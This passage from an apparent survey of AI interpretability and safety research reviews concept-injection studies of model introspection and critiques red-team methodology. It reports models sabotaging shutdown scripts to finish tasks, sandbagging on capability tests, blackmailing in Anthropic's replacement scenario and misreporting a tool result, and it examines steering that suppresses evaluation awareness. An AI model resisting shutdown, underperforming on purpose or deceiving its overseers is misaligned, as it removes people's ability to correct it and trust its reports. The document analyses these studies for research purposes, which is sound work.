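The researchers then chose a value of α for each of the five removable skills and tested the edits from new starting positions. All five skills stayed at 0 successes in 20 attempts. The other skills kept 52% of their normal success on average, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another. Four of the five edits reduced at least one unrelated skill to zero. Testing only the target skills would have made all five edits look completely successful.

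For one skill, a random change of equal size reduced success by only about 25%. The direction of the edit therefore mattered, even though the edit affected much more than its target.

The limited selectivity disappeared when the researchers removed more than one skill. Removing two at once left the others at 10% success, even though the researchers reduced α to keep the combined change roughly the same size. When they removed three or more, the robot failed at everything. Performance also collapsed when they removed two skills one after the other. The skill vectors were nearly perpendicular (average cosine similarity about 0.01), so directions that barely overlap can still interfere with each other.

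A suppressed skill may also remain in the network. After 250 steps of retraining on one removed skill, the edited network succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a network that had never learned the skill succeeded in none after the same training.

### When the label fits but the feature does not matter

A feature can closely match a behaviour without affecting it, but may still affect the model's answers to other prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and seem to promote green-related words. Both are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second leaves it unchanged. But when the model is asked "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting the second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

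In a preliminary test, Anthropic's researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, each containing only one feature that changed the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer, then scored the right feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). When the model was given examples of the texts that activated each feature, the average score was 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding information about which later features each one influenced improved the average to 0.381.

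*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* examines a feature that correlated strongly with mistakes in GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences like the Mary-and-John example and compared SAE features on the 61 it got wrong with those on the 239 it got right. The feature, number 17,491 and labelled "cryptographic keys", had an average activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations.

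The reason was a word in the prompts. In 45 sentences, the object that one person gave to the other was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them. It failed on only 19 of the other 255. A tempting explanation is that the model confused house keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name. The researchers tested this explanation in three ways:

- **Ablation.** If the feature caused the failures, removing it should have helped. Accuracy on the 45 sentences instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one sentence.
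- **Raw activations.** A classifier using the original activations predicted failures with a score of 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing. The 100 most strongly correlated SAE features scored 0.927, and feature 17,491 alone scored 0.839.
- **New prompts.** The researchers generated the sentences with five random seeds. The failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 had the strongest correlation only once.

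The ablation is the most important result because accuracy had plenty of room to improve. It rules out the simple explanation that removing this feature at layer 8 would restore the right answer, but not an earlier cause or a group of features working together. The next two features had differences of 2.90 and 2.89 standard deviations, so other features probably carried much of the same information. These near-ties also make it less surprising that the top feature changed between seeds.

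The effect of the word itself is much better established, because the program that generated the sentences chose the objects at random and "the keys" led to many more failures with every seed. The researchers had found something in the prompt that causes the model's mistakes, but had not found the feature through which it does so.

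## Do language models notice concepts injected into their activations?

If models could report accurately on their own internal states, developers could ask them about reasoning that their outputs don't reveal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether they can by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, sometimes said they did and named the concept. Other researchers have since tested several less striking explanations for these answers.

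### The experiment

Lindsey computed a direction for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activation just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey added the direction to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the reply.

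A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect an injected concept, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. In one failed trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer. It could have noticed the odd word by reading its own output.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. This figure may be slightly too high because it is the best result among the strengths and layers tested. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Random directions had to be about four times as strong as the concept directions to produce any detections, and even then produced them in only 9 of 100 trials.

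Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and makes no claim about subjective experience. His definition of introspection requires the model to represent a fact about its own state before reporting it, for example that a thought is unusual, but he did not demonstrate such a representation directly.

### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a change in the logits that is too small to alter the answer.

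*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the logits of "yes" and "no" in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Without an injection, the logit of "yes" was 3.96 below that of "no". An injection at the first layer, at the highest strength tested, narrowed this gap by 3.19 on average, to 0.77. The model would still typically answer "no", but if those were the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" would rise from about 2% to 32%.

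The same injections raised the difference by 3.22 for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. After adjusting for the model's normal preference for "no", the researchers could have reported a detection accuracy of 97.3%, but the general shift explained all of it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reached the same conclusion about this model. Godet's *Introspection or confusion?* had already found matching patterns for the two kinds of question in Mistral 22B and smaller models.

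Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* suggests that injection makes models less confident rather than more inclined to say "yes". In tests of 14 open models, injection tended to weaken strong preferences for either "yes" or "no". For example, it moved several models towards "no" on questions like "Is the Earth round?"

Sridharan found that injection shifted models' answers to the detection question towards "yes" by an average of only 0.013 logits more than their answers to factual questions, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But the models varied widely, with an extra shift of +4.14 logits in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and −2.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The average is good evidence that open models don't share a consistent detection signal, but weaker evidence that none of them has one.

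*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), a much larger replication, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent replies, the average detection rate peaked at layer 30 in both models, at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. On plain factual questions, injection mostly moved the logits towards "no", so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the detections in these models.

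Stricter controls revealed a narrower bias. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the experiment, including the statement that half the trials would be controls, but replaced the detection question with unrelated ones. With strong injections at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real detection question, but high enough to suggest that the wording accounts for some of the apparent detections.

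In another test, the model was shown a conversation with a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, injecting a concept into Qwen or Llama made it answer "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Its claims about itself at those layers are therefore poor evidence of introspection.

At early layers, the models claimed injections in themselves much more often than in another model. Lederman and Mahowald originally took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that a longer question about the model itself also produced few detections. Shortening the question about another model produced more "yes" answers, though often still fewer than the original question about the model itself. Prompt length therefore caused much of the gap.

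### Naming the concept

The injected direction can also lead the model to name the concept correctly without any introspection. If a "bread" direction remains active during the reply, it makes "bread" a more likely continuation of "the injected thought is about". More generally, Morris and Plunkett describe in *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* how an intervention may cause an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the internal state the report describes.

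Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones here, because the injected direction doesn't directly favour them. In the study by Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen named 4,733 wrong concepts, and 74.8% of them were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The grader accepted words related to the injected concept as correct, which explains why the wrong answers were unrelated to it but not why so many were the same word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

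Two other results support this conclusion. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, claims of detection were almost as common in Qwen's answers, but the right concept appeared much less often if the injection was at a later layer. Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the injection layer, compared with about 12.

Sridharan tested the same idea by injecting one concept, such as "masquerades", and asking whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". Injecting the concept named in the question did not shift the answer further towards "yes" than injecting an unrelated one did. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

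In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, using fixed text for both sides, and removed the injection before asking the question. The model could then access the injection only through what it had stored about the earlier text. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled between trials, so a leftover tendency to say an injected word such as "death" would not directly favour the right number.

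The model's choice was read with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Near the end of the model, the readout gave "programming" 99.9% of the time when that concept was injected and "death" 89% of the time when that one was, but it never gave "cats" or "bread". These figures come from the best of 24 prompts. They show that information about some concepts persists after the injection stops, though the signal weakens in the last few layers.

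The persistence of an injected concept does not show that the model recognises the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found the most information about the concept under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance. Detection and information about the concept were correlated across prompts in this model, but not significantly in two larger ones.

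Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt only described the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When it also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Injection barely changed answers to clear factual questions, but it shifted answers to some questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. This fits Sridharan's suggestion that injection interacts with uncertainty, although the effect on the detection question was larger.

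### An unusual state or an injected thought?

A model may detect something unusual without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, every injected trial was also unusual, so either kind of detection would produce the same answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding trials with an odd prompt but no injection. The prompt described the model as obsessed with a certain concept, with everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

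Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials, but also classified many of the odd prompts as injections. This mistake is understandable when the only alternative is "no injection", so the researchers ran a fairer test that also let the models report a manipulated prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed.

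These results are consistent with models being generally sensitive to unusual states. They don't show that the models lack self-monitoring, because a monitor could register a state without identifying its cause. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own representations, and a rule that reports any unusually large activation would not qualify. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts detection of an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change, doesn't rely on the model's output and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words.

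### Finding the place of an injection

A general bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify which sentence received an injection. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked the model which one. For injections at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance for injections at later layers.

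Godet became less sceptical after finding that small models could locate injections. He suggests they may detect a change but be biased against reporting it when asked directly.

Zou and colleagues made the task harder by letting the model answer "none". They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and scored only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy was 54.5% for Qwen, 44.3% for Llama and 66.0% for Gemma. On trials without an injection, Qwen correctly answered "none" 89.4% of the time, Llama 62.8% and Gemma 87.8%.

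When the researchers injected random directions of matched length, accuracy was below chance. Accuracy was also low when they replaced a token with the concept word and injected nothing, so the models were not simply detecting an odd word. But the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the averages don't apply to concepts in general.

They also found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. When they injected a concept at one position but redirected these heads to another, the models most often named the second position. An injection can therefore affect the answer by changing where the model attends. This change in attention is a real internal signal, but a model could use it without identifying the concept or representing it as a thought.

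### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B answers yes or no when asked whether a concept has been injected (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They used transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP, to find features involved in the answer.

Some features, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "no" by default when the model is asked whether a concept was injected. Many features earlier in the model respond to particular kinds of injection and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the leading gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Features that promote "yes" had no comparable effect.

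They also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that makes the model say "yes". If it did, adding the difference v between two concept directions and adding −v should not both produce detections, because they move the activation in opposite ways along that direction. But both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction, but weaker evidence against a loss of confidence. An injection might weaken a default "no" if it moves the activation far enough in any direction. Testing whether the same gates weaken on ordinary factual questions would help separate detection from this more general effect.

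The default "no" develops after the model's initial training on text. The base version of Gemma reported detecting an injected concept in 42.3% of trials without an injection, and about as often in trials with one. OLMo, another open model, reliably distinguished the two kinds of trials only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Removing a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. This supports Godet's suggestion that models detect more than they report. A greater tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the whole increase, because false alarms rose much less.

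### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different models and abilities, so their results support different versions of the claim.

| Study | Models | Where and when they injected | Version of the claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About two-thirds through the model, until the end of the reply | Some models occasionally detect and name a concept |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One or two sentences, with the best results at early layers | A small model can locate an injection, but its yes-or-no detection is an artifact |
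| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Many layers, usually until the end of the reply | Large models can detect something unusual without knowing what it is |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Middle third of the layers, stopping before the question | Information about a concept persists and can affect later answers |
| Singh and colleagues | Five open models | Mainly the last line of the prompt | Models may detect an unusual state, but don't reliably identify an injection as its cause |
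| Macar and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | Mainly layer 37 of 62 | Detection involves more than one "yes" direction |
| Zou and colleagues | Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | One of ten tokens | Small models can locate some selected concepts |

Injection strengths are also hard to compare across layers and studies. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that concept directions in Gemma 3 27B are about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21, so multiplying them by 2 makes a much larger change at layer 41. Hahami and colleagues first scaled every direction to length 1, so their strength of 5 isn't comparable with Lindsey's 2.

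The Claude result is hard to check because researchers outside Anthropic can't inject directions into Claude models. Lindsey's yes-or-no control only counted answers, so it doesn't rule out a general shift in the logits like the one in Llama 3.1 8B. But the shift in Llama was too small to change its typical answer, whereas Opus gave explicit and correct reports. The results from small models therefore suggest a possible explanation for the Claude result but don't establish it.

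Success criteria and layers help explain the sharpest apparent contradiction, which concerns Llama 3.1 405B. An independent attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on this model found no successes in 400 injected trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. It used two concepts and counted a trial as a success only if the model detected the injection, named the concept, did so in the right order and remained coherent. Weak injections produced coherent replies that didn't name the concept, and strong ones produced nonsense that named it.

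That experiment injected the concepts at layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that worked best in Claude, and further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with the same model at layer 30, where it correctly identified 12.9% of concepts. At layer 80 it identified only 0.7%, which would mean about three successes in 400 trials, so finding none is compatible with their results. The null result suggests that not every large chat model behaves like Claude at a similar depth, but testing two concepts at late layers can't show that Llama never detects an injection.

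## Does a red-team finding describe the model or the test?

In the introspection experiments, small changes to a prompt changed how often models claimed to detect an injection. Red-teaming results can depend on the prompt even more, because researchers write the whole scenario, including the model's goal, the obstacles to it and often the only way around them. If the model then lies or disobeys, the scenario may explain this better than any general tendency does.

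In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's capability to do something from its propensity to attempt it. A single transcript can be enough to show a capability, but to show a propensity, researchers need to know how often the behaviour occurs and whether it continues when they remove the parts of the scenario that encourage it.

### How a scenario can produce the behaviour it reports

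Ambiguous instructions can make a misunderstanding look like a hidden motive. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) describes an experiment on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model DeepSeek R1 read a document saying that models scoring above 50% on some arithmetic questions would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less, which looked like self-protection. However, the document also said that the developers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and in its written reasoning R1 often interpreted this as an instruction to score low.

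Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence, made the document longer, and moved the policy to a list of changes at the bottom, with a note that it had been taken out so that models would not see it. Sandbagging fell to 4.2%. The same changes reduced it from 31.6% to 0% in OpenAI's o3. Gerson and Aditya conclude that ambiguity fully explains the behaviour, but besides clarifying what the user wanted, their edits made the policy easier to overlook and suggested that the model should disregard it. A cleaner test would leave the policy where it was and add one sentence asking for the highest possible score.

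A scenario can also lead the model towards the behaviour. In another of their examples, a model had to describe every file in a folder. One file was a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, that told it to leave the note out of its report to avoid retraining. If the model leaves it out, researchers can't tell whether it wanted to avoid retraining or was just following the note, which supplied both the action and the reason.

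Selection can make a rare behaviour look common. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, the chance of at least one bad transcript in 100 runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a striking transcript means little without the number of attempts. Trying 100 scenarios and reporting the worst one is the same mistake as ranking attention heads and reporting the top head's effect on the same data. Fresh runs of the worst scenario would give an accurate rate for it, but wouldn't show how typical it is.

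### Models that resisted shutdown

In July 2025, Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* reported that several OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Each model had to solve simple maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could request it anyway, or disable the shutdown script and finish the problems. o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

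Palisade Research then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Critics pointed out that the models still had conflicting instructions, because they couldn't finish the problems if they shut down. Palisade therefore tried four clearer prompts, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

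Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined a similar environment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning and then changed the scenario to test what they had found. The table shows how often Gemini complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
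| Told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The low figures for Gemini partly reflect a strict definition, which counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance. A model that looked at the shutdown script and then complied would fail. Palisade Research counted only successful sabotage, which helps to explain why Gemini had a perfect record there after being told to allow shutdown.

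Gemini's reasoning suggested another explanation for some failures. In 89% of the runs where it was told to comply but didn't, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the message as a puzzle may disable the script in an attempt to do what the user wants.

The last version in the table is the best evidence against a drive to survive because, unlike a drive to finish the task, such a drive should still cause resistance after the maths is finished. The results with clarified instructions are weaker evidence because they show only that the models put an explicit instruction ahead of any wish to continue, not that they have no such wish.

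One of the original experiments, however, seems to suggest a preference for survival. When Palisade Research told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance to shutdown increased substantially in every model tested. Google DeepMind found no effect from a similar threat, but added it only to instructions that already produced perfect compliance. A weak preference for survival might affect behaviour only when the instructions leave room for it. Alternatively, the dramatic wording may have made the scenario look more like fiction, as the Palisade researchers suspect.

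The two teams also got different results from clarifying the instructions. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes the reverse test, a small replication in Palisade's environment. There, o4-mini sabotaged shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and never did with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, though the true rate with those could still be up to about 3%. For this model, the wording therefore seems to matter more than the differences between the environments. The new instructions changed several parts of the prompt at once, so the replication can't show which words mattered.

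In a later reply, a Palisade researcher agreed that the models resisted largely to complete the task and said that Palisade had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive. The researcher added that the instruction giving shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. The researcher also argued that some prompt can always be found that removes a behaviour, so how hard researchers had to search for a prompt that produces it matters more. Palisade saw resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of a long search, although this doesn't settle why the models resisted.

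The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the behaviour means for safety. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, a critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what researchers have long feared. Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on (instrumental convergence), so it doesn't need a separate survival drive to resist shutdown. One of the researchers replied that a goal supplied by the prompt, which another instruction can override, is much less dangerous than one the model carries across situations. The experiments support the claim that some models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their work, even when told to allow shutdown, but they provide little evidence that the models valued their own survival.

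### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with people's intentions) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing separately for the water and the bird. The anecdote can't show which without a record of how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

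The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences. He recorded every session and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim's signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was repeated requests for an orange. A simpler explanation than grammar was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published the results.

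Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes human-like intentions. Their example is a widely repeated story in which GPT-4 deceived a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. They also argue that "perfect behaviour" is a poor null hypothesis because models make random mistakes, so an occasional lapse is not evidence of a hidden goal.

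A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies accepted much of this, but argued that whether a study needs controls depends on its purpose. Controls are essential for claims about propensity, but matter less for claims about capability if the model does something too sophisticated to happen by chance. Red-teaming often aims to disprove a universal claim, such as "this model always follows its developer's rules", and one counterexample is enough to do that.

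This is a good defence of publishing isolated failures, but researchers still need to show that each failure is a real counterexample. A model that follows a reasonable interpretation of conflicting instructions has not clearly broken a rule. So red-teamers need to check that the instructions were clear, even if they may not need to know how common a failure is.

The dispute over language is harder to resolve. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves off stage. The reply was that words such as "believes" and "wants" can describe the character, and that the model's usual assistant character is the one people meet. Deception is also difficult to define without mentioning beliefs, since it means trying to make someone believe something false. Researchers could test such descriptions more easily by using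 them to predict what the model will do in a new scenario.

### Changing one part of the scenario

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson used controlled edits to study why Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, sometimes reported wrongdoing. Kimi's task was to improve a company's email asking investors for money. It found a legal review showing that the main customer used the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email.

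When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with routine content, the rate fell to 0%, so something in that material was necessary. Removing only the ethical concerns reduced the rate to 35%, a much larger effect than any other single edit had. The rate fell to about 3% only when they also removed several other possible reasons, such as the legal risk. Testing one reason at a time would have missed how the reasons combined, just as ablating one component can miss the effect of its backup.

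The recipient also mattered. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 23% when writing to a regulator, and 11% when writing to landlords. A general willingness to expose wrongdoing would not predict this pattern. Aditya and Gerson suggest that Kimi responds to the recipient's financial stake in the company. They also warn that it can be hard to know everything a prompt edit has changed.

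A more closely matched comparison can isolate a single cause. Suppose a model seems to do poor work whenever its task is part of safety research. Researchers could give it the same coding tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as research to make models more capable. Suppose it completes 40% of the tasks with the safety description and 60% with the capabilities description (invented numbers).

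If a model scores 40% on tasks framed with safety wording, the tasks might only be difficult. If it scores higher on the same tasks under a second framing, difficulty can't explain the gap. The gap would show that the framing affects the score, but not why. The model might object to the work, or the safety wording might make the instructions harder to follow. Running the same comparison on other models would help distinguish these explanations, since confusing wording should lower their scores too.

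### Steering a model to act as if it were deployed

Even a clear and neutral scenario can mislead researchers if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the scenario as a test. Aditya and Gerson distinguish this from simulation awareness, in which a model notices that a situation looks artificial but doesn't work out what the researchers are measuring. Kimi mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs and behaved much the same in those runs as in the others, but this comparison misses any suspicion that the model didn't express. In one set of audits, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation, and warned that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

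Researchers have tried to suppress models' awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes steering the model's activations away from directions associated with tests. Some directions came from sparse autoencoder features, and others came from pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they called a scenario real or fictional. Steering made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it misbehave more. With Claude Opus 4.5, similar steering also reduced mentions of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour.

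Anthropic computed "testing" directions at every layer of Claude Opus 4.6 by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports the results for nine alignment tests. In six, the model showed almost no sign of awareness that it was being tested, even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering away from the "testing" directions steadily reduced both the model's mentions of a test and the signs of awareness in its activations.

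If misbehaviour increases after this kind of steering, awareness of being tested may have been restraining the model. This is difficult to check because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model whose behaviour in both settings is known. The researchers trained it on documents saying that it used Python type hints (optional labels for data types) during evaluations but not in deployment. The documents also described a cue that always meant a test. Further training then reinforced the use of type hints in evaluations.

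Steering made this model act as if it were deployed even when the cue was present. The researchers had computed the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so they could not have fitted it to the planted behaviour. This is good evidence that such a direction can counteract evaluation awareness. But type hints are harmless, so this test could not show whether the direction also affected the model's willingness to cause harm.

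A replication by the UK AI Security Institute suggests this is a serious concern. The team used GLM-5, another open Chinese model, in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, where a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. As a control, they built directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as sentences about whether a book was on the top or bottom shelf. According to gentic.news, the book direction changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a direction built to represent evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent statements that the situation was a test.

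Adding and subtracting the book direction had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. In Jung and colleagues' experiment on steering stories, opposite effects helped support the direction's label. The book result shows that they are not enough to establish a label, because a direction can produce opposite effects even if it doesn't represent what its label says.

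The book direction might by chance overlap with the direction for evaluation awareness, and awareness could then still explain both results. Or GLM-5 may have been close to a tipping point between blackmail and restraint, where many different directions could change its decision. Researchers could compare these explanations by measuring the overlap and by steering with directions from at least 20 unrelated sentence pairs, all scaled to the same length. Without such controls, an increase in blackmail after steering is weak evidence that awareness had been preventing it.

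Directions that work in one model may also fail in another. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways of building them on Kimi K2.5, including four from Anthropic's reports on Claude models. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with evaluation awareness. Another direction reduced harm at every strength, whether it made the model more or less aware. Harmful behaviour therefore need not follow changes in awareness.

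Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute built simulated coding sessions that GPT-5 and three Claude models could not reliably distinguish from real ones when asked to classify the transcripts. This avoids the side effects of steering. But a model that can't classify a finished transcript might still react to something in the scenario while it is working.

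### Checking descriptions of a model's activations

Researchers would find it easier to tell whether a test had affected a model if they could read its suspicions directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this purpose. One copy of the language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. If h is the activation, z its description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

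‖h − R(z)‖²

Before this training, both copies learn from summaries of the text that produced the activations. This helps keep the descriptions readable, but the reconstruction loss does not require them to be true. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations, yet their descriptions often contained false details about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

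Since a description can sound convincing and still be wrong, the researchers checked important ones by other means. In the audit before the release of Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight clues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. These examples were good independent evidence because the NLA had not been used to create them.

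In another case that looked like deception, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report tool results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers saw no sign that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance and that this answer had influenced its reply more than the tool's result had, but the graph did not directly test the model's motive.

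In a separate experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the old and new descriptions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random direction. This shows that the description was connected to the model's choice. But Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, so steering could have hidden the reward instead of turning it into a penalty. Replacing "reward" with an unrelated word would help separate these explanations.

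Evaluation awareness is harder to corroborate because researchers can't observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the NLA descriptions changed as expected:

- **Tests and real use.** They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any one of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. In real coding sessions, the figure was 2 of 50, or 4%, and both sessions were about designing evaluations.
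- **Steering.** On six evaluations, steering towards the "testing" direction increased measured awareness, and steering away from it reduced it.
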